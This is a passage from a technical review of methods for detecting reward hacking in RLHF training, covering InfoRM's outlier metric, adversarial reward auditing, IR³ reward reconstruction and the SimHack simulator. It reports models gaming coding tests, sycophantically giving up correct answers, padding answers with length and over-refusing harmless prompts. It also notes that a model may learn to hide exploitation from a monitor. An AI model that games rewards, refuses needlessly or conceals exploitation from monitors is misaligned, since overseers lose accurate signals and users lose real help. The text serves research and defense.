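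Reward and true performance can diverge early or late in training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two while training Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. When the model exploited a preference for long answers, its performance peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising. On coding problems, performance collapsed soon after the model discovered how to pass the tests without solving the problem. With sycophancy, here meaning giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, reward and performance stayed together for much of the run before separating, so a few early checks would have missed the failure.

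The signal also depends on how independent the second measure is. Suppose training raises the share of harmful answers from 10% to 15% and the share of answers that open with an apology from 20% to 90%, among harmful and harmless answers alike. If a judge catches every harmful answer without an apology but misses 60% of those with one, it would count 8.8% of answers as harmful before training and 6.9% afterwards. The developer would see both scores improve while the policy became more harmful.

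Even a sound measure gives only an average, which doesn't show which answers exploit the reward or how. Repeated human checks are also slow and expensive. Several newer methods therefore look for exploitation in a reward model's internal activity. These methods still need an independent measure to confirm that the answers they flag are bad.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

InfoRM is a reward model designed to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend an earlier version from 2024 and add a way to detect exploitation. An encoder, built on a language model, converts each answer into a list of numbers called its latent representation. A small network then calculates the reward from those numbers alone. The training objective is

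$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ the latent representation and $Y$ the preference label. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts the label, and the second penalises it for carrying anything else about the text. The weight $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty on the policy.

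Neither term is practical to calculate directly, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound. For each latent dimension, the encoder outputs a mean $m(x)$ and a spread $v(x)$, and training draws a noisy value $s = m(x) + v(x)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. If $g$ is the network that calculates the reward, the objective for one pair is

$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) \;-\; \beta \sum_{x \in \{x_w,\,x_l\}} \text{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(m(x), v(x)^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big]$$

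with the KL term summed over all latent dimensions. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The second charges the encoder whenever its output differs from standard noise. In a dimension with a spread of 1, a mean of 0 costs nothing and carries no information, while a mean of 1 costs 0.5 nats and a mean of 2 costs 2 nats. Encoding a feature is worthwhile only if it improves the predicted labels by enough to cover that cost.

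A source cue could easily pass through this bottleneck, because information counts as relevant under the objective if it predicts the label. If generator A wrote every chosen answer, A's style predicts every label, and harmlessness adds no information about the label once the encoder has recorded the style. The encoder may then reach the lowest loss by keeping the style and discarding harmlessness. This follows from the objective, but Miao and colleagues did not test it.

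InfoRM's bottleneck should work better against cues that only weakly predict the label. Llama-2-7B policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model. Across four base models, InfoRM improved accuracy on RewardBench, which tests reward models on unfamiliar data, by 1.2 to 3.8 points. On held-out harmlessness pairs from Anthropic, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4.

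### Exploiting answers as outliers

Miao and colleagues ran answers from before and after reinforcement learning through InfoRM's encoder. GPT-4 identified the answers that exploited the reward by checking them for excessive caution, irrelevance, and wordy or repetitive text. In the latent space, most of the trained policy's normal answers were close to the starting model's answers, while the answers that exploited the reward were far from them. The researchers found this pattern with four language models and 15 datasets.

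They attribute this to the bottleneck removing ordinary variation between answers, so that normal answers form a compact cluster and those that depart from human preferences fall outside it. In a standard reward model's latent space, the answers were more scattered, and outliers were not a reliable sign of exploitation. The method therefore requires an InfoRM reward model rather than whichever one the developer already has.

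The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) turns this pattern into a number that a developer can track during training:

1. The encoder converts answers from the starting model and the current policy into latent representations.
2. The starting model's representations give a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each policy answer $s$ then has a squared Mahalanobis distance, $D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$.
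3. If the starting representations are roughly normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. This gives a p-value, the probability that one of the starting model's own answers would lie at least as far from the mean.
4. The MOP is the share of the policy's answers with a p-value below 0.01.

The covariance matrix matters because some directions vary much more than others. For example, the starting answers might have a variance of 1 in one direction of a two-dimensional space and 0.04 in the other. An answer one unit from the mean in the first direction has $D^2 = 1$ and a p-value of 0.61. An answer one unit from the mean in the second direction has $D^2 = 25$ and a p-value of about 0.000004. Straight-line distance is the same for both answers, and in a test on Llama-2-7B it failed to separate exploiting answers from normal ones. If the policy had not changed, the MOP would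 be about 1%.

When Miao and colleagues trained policies against a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. They propose stopping training when this happens. They also subtract a multiple of the distance $D$ from each answer's reward as a penalty.

InfoRM alone removed the visible exploitation on helpfulness prompts, but on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts the policy's win rate still declined late in training. The table compares InfoRM policies with policies trained on a standard reward model and an ordinary KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers to the harmlessness prompts. The remaining comparisons were ties.

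| Model | InfoRM alone: won / lost | InfoRM with distance penalty: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |

With the distance penalty, InfoRM won more comparisons than it lost on all four models, but without the penalty it lost more than it won on two of them. The policies trained with the penalty also had a low MOP, but this is weak evidence of success because the penalty directly reduces the distance that the MOP measures. The win rates are better evidence, although GPT-4 both judged the comparisons and supplied the exploitation labels.

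GPT-4's criteria for exploitation covered caution and verbosity but not harmful content in an appealing style. The outlier test might also miss exploitation of cues that show which model wrote an answer. If model A wrote all the chosen answers and the developer fine-tuned the starting model on them, the starting model already writes like A, so a harmful answer in A's style may fall inside the normal cluster. This is an inference, because these experiments did not vary the generators.

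### Auditing the reward during training

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) trains a classifier, the auditor, to detect exploitation from a frozen reward model's hidden activations. A second language model acts as an adversary and searches for answers that score well but aren't good, and the auditor learns to detect them. For each answer, the auditor takes the activations just before the reward model's final layer and outputs a probability $A$ that the high score is genuine.

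The auditor needs examples of both genuine and exploiting answers. The genuine ones are chosen answers from the preference data, which Beigi and colleagues checked against a measure of true performance on the task. The exploiting ones have to come from the adversary, but some of its high-scoring answers may be good, so a rule picks out the suspicious ones.

Let $h_w$, $h_l$ and $h_a$ be the reward model's hidden activity for the chosen answer, the rejected answer and the adversary's answer to one prompt, and let $R_w$, $R_l$ and $R_a$ be their rewards. The rule combines two quantities:

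$$C = \cos(h_w - h_l,\; h_a - h_l), \qquad G = \max\left(0,\ \frac{R_a - R_w}{|R_w - R_l|}\right)$$

$C$ measures how closely the direction in which the adversary's answer differs from the rejected answer matches the direction in which the chosen answer does. $G$ measures how far the reward for the adversary's answer exceeds the reward for the chosen answer. The suspicion score, $(1-C)\,G$, is high when the adversary's answer earns more reward than the chosen answer but differs from the rejected answer in another direction. If the rewards are 1 for the rejected answer, 2 for the chosen answer and 3 for the adversary's, then $G = 1$, and the score is 0.8 when $C = 0.2$ but only 0.1 when $C = 0.9$.

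The trained auditor then adjusts the reward during ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploiting answers with similarly high rewards, the auditor's output $A$ averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploiting ones. GPT-4, which saw only the text, separated the groups less clearly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly a low $A$ reduces the reward. At $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps about 4%.

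Multiplying the reward works only if rewards are positive. If an exploiting answer scores −2 and $A^\gamma$ is 0.04, the gated reward is −0.08, so the auditor has raised the answer's score. Adding a constant to every reward changes no preference under the Bradley–Terry model, but it can change which answer has the higher gated reward. A developer has to choose a positive scale before using the gate, and that choice affects what the policy learns.

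The results for Llama-3.1-8B show less exploitation with little or no loss of performance:

| Measure | Before RL | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Reward ensemble | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 157 |
| Summary quality (ROUGE-L) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
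| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 40.6% | 18.4% |
| Code that passes held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.5% | 38.4% |

ARA nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy, but gaming in code remained almost five times as common as before training. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the adversary's answers and ran reinforcement learning without the auditor. This lowered sycophancy to 43.1% and gaming to 32.3%, so the auditor contributed more than the extra data alone.

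The auditor's reported accuracy varies between tests. Its average AUC across the three tasks is 0.82, so it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploiting one 82% of the time. The AUC for sycophancy is also 0.82, but the researchers elsewhere report error rates of 6.8% and 8.6% for that task. A classifier with those error rates must have an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results must come from different test answers. The auditor is probably less accurate on some kinds of answer than the error rates suggest.

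An auditor trained on sycophancy also detected length exploitation fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. A developer therefore can't assume that an auditor trained on one kind of exploitation will detect another.

None of the three tasks measured harmful answers. Source cues would be particularly difficult for ARA because it relies on the preference data to determine what is genuine. If A wrote every chosen answer, all the auditor's genuine examples have A's style, and the direction from rejected to chosen answers partly represents that style. A harmful answer in A's style would then have a high $C$ and a low suspicion score. Filtering harmful answers out of the chosen set would not remove the style. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with the preference direction,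 or caused by flaws in the preference data, may need other remedies.

### Reconstructing the reward after training

IR³ works after training has finished and doesn't need the original reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare the model's answers from before and after training and infer what reward would explain the change. For each prompt $x$, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model, then train a new reward network $R$ to identify the trained model's answer:

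$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained model}) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The best-fitting reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose training makes one of five answers four times as likely and leaves the probabilities of the other four unchanged. The network should then give the first answer a probability of $4/(4+1+1+1+1)$, or 50%.

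Apart from scale and the constant, this is the same quantity as DPO's implicit reward. IR³ estimates it from sampled answers, so it could in principle audit a DPO-trained model without access to the trained or reference model's probabilities. Beigi and colleagues tested IR³ on models trained with explicit reward models, so they could compare the reconstructed reward with the original. The rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models. A policy trained on the reconstructed reward was hard to distinguish from the original trained model, winning 48% of comparisons on average.

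A faithful reconstruction includes everything that training changed, good and bad. To separate the parts, the researchers split the network's internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder. The final reward layer is linear, so the reward is approximately a sum of the features' contributions:

$$\hat R = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $\omega_i$ is its fixed effect on the reward, and $c$ is a constant. The next step requires about 100 to 500 known examples of exploitation. For each feature, the researchers calculate its average contribution on these examples, subtract its normal average, and divide by its normal standard deviation. They flag the feature if its contribution is positive and the result exceeds 2.

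For example, if a feature normally contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.7 on the bad examples, its value is 3 and the method flags it. A general helpfulness feature might contribute 2.0 normally and 2.4 on the bad examples, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It adds more reward than the first feature, but its value is only 0.8, so the method does not flag it.

This threshold may be too strict for a source cue spread over many traits. The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, but an average over 100 bad examples varies only about a tenth as much. A trait elevated by half a standard deviation would therefore be clearly distinguishable from chance but still fall well short of 2. If an author's style consisted of 20 such traits, the rule could miss all of them.

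On Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the problem was over-cautious refusal, the method flagged 19 features. GPT-4o summarised the text that activated them, and the features fell into three groups: stock refusals, hedging and deference, and phrases invoking safety. The researchers then used the flagged features' total contribution to detect answers that exploited the reward model. The table gives the AUROC (the same measure as the AUC above).

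| Type of exploitation | Original reward score | Simple rule for that type | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic errors in the reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excess length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Over-cautious refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

IR³ scored 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the reward scores and simple rules together. It had the advantage of known examples of each type of exploitation, so these figures don't show how well it would find an unfamiliar type.

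The flagged features can also guide a repair. In the version that worked best on refusals, further reinforcement learning rewarded the unflagged features and penalised the flagged ones. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and correct refusals of harmful prompts rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. A KL penalty during the original training lowered refusals of harmless prompts only to 18.2% and reduced correct refusals to 88.2%. Another repair uses less compute. It samples 16 answers per prompt, keeps the best under the corrected reward, and fine-tunes the model on them, which lowered refusals of harmless prompts to 11.5%.

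These measurements count refusals and don't show how harmful the remaining answers were. They are still the most relevant results here for safety developers, because the repair reduced over-refusal without increasing compliance with harmful requests.

### Predicting exploitation before training

A developer may also want to know how long a planned training run can continue before exploitation becomes widespread. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers exploit the reward. The study used coding tasks in which a model can earn full reward without a correct solution, and a detector labelled each answer as correct, exploiting or neither.

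SimHack is a simulator that stores the probability of each label for every training prompt. At each simulated step, it samples labels from these probabilities and updates the probabilities using patterns learned from real training runs. Exploitation on one prompt can make exploitation on other prompts more likely. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times for exploitation, which is useful because real runs with identical settings also differ.

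The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then predicted the onset in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85. When they instead used five real runs of each plan to predict the others, the average error was 23.5% and the correlation was 0.67. Both methods had zero error on one plan, and excluding it raises the average errors to 12.9% and 26.9%.

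The starting rate of exploitation poorly predicted when it would take over. Sampling more answers per prompt could make the onset earlier, presumably because the model was more likely to discover a rare exploit. Starting with the easiest problems also led to early exploitation. Four prompt orders that the researchers chose with SimHack delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

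SimHack's reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one full run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves computation once it replaces three full runs. But it can predict only exploitation that the detector recognises. Applying it to harmlessness would require a reliable way to label answers that exploit a safety reward model. The tests did not include learned reward models or preference data. SimHack also simulates a policy learning from its own samples, so it doesn't describe ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

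### Choosing among the methods

The methods differ mainly in what the developer must already have:

| Method | Access needed | Known exploitation needed? | Tested on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between scores | Trained score and an independent measure | No | Depends on the measure |
| InfoRM's MOP | InfoRM reward model and answers from before and during training | Only to check that outliers are bad | Yes, on harmlessness prompts |
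| ARA | Reward model's hidden activity | No, but a true performance measure checks the genuine examples | No |
| IR³ | Answers from before and after training | About 100 to 500 examples | Yes, on refusals |
| SimHack | Reference runs and the starting model's answers | A working detector | No |

An outside auditor could use IR³ on a finished model if its earlier version is also available. ARA suits a developer who controls the whole reinforcement learning process, since it took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. For DPO, the developer could train a separate InfoRM model on the same pairs and calculate the MOP for saved copies of the policy. This is untested, and the separate model may learn a different shortcut than the policy did.

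Deng and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hide exploitation from a monitor that affects its reward. Once a detector is part of the reward, a falling alarm rate could therefore mean either less exploitation or better concealment. Keeping one detector or judge out of training would help the developer tell the difference.

Independent replication matters here because the evidence comes from few groups. The results given above for the MOP, ARA, IR³ and SimHack come from the researchers who developed each method, and the same five researchers worked on both ARA and IR³, with a sixth joining them on IR³. Both projects included the 2024 version of InfoRM as a comparison. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy from 67.6% to 43.7% in one, and needless refusals from 23.4% to 14.5% in the other. Helpfulness in the sycophancy test also fell, from 79.2 to 65.2. These comparisons give some outside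 support for the bottleneck but don't test the MOP.

Safety data from several models also remains largely untested. Miao and colleagues trained their reward models on Anthropic's data, whose harmlessness answers came from a single model. IR³ reconstructed a reward model from the UltraFeedback project, whose responses came from many models, and a policy trained on the reconstruction behaved much like the original policy. But that data is not specific to safety, and neither test included a check for source cues.

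Researchers could test the detectors directly by planting a source cue. They would train one reward model on safety pairs in which model A's answer always wins and another on pairs in which models A and B win equally often, then train a policy against each. People would label the policies' answers for harm without knowing which policy wrote them. The detectors should flag the harmful answers in A's style but not the harmless ones. A detector that flagged both would be detecting the style, not the harm, and one that flagged neither would have learned to treat A's style as normal.
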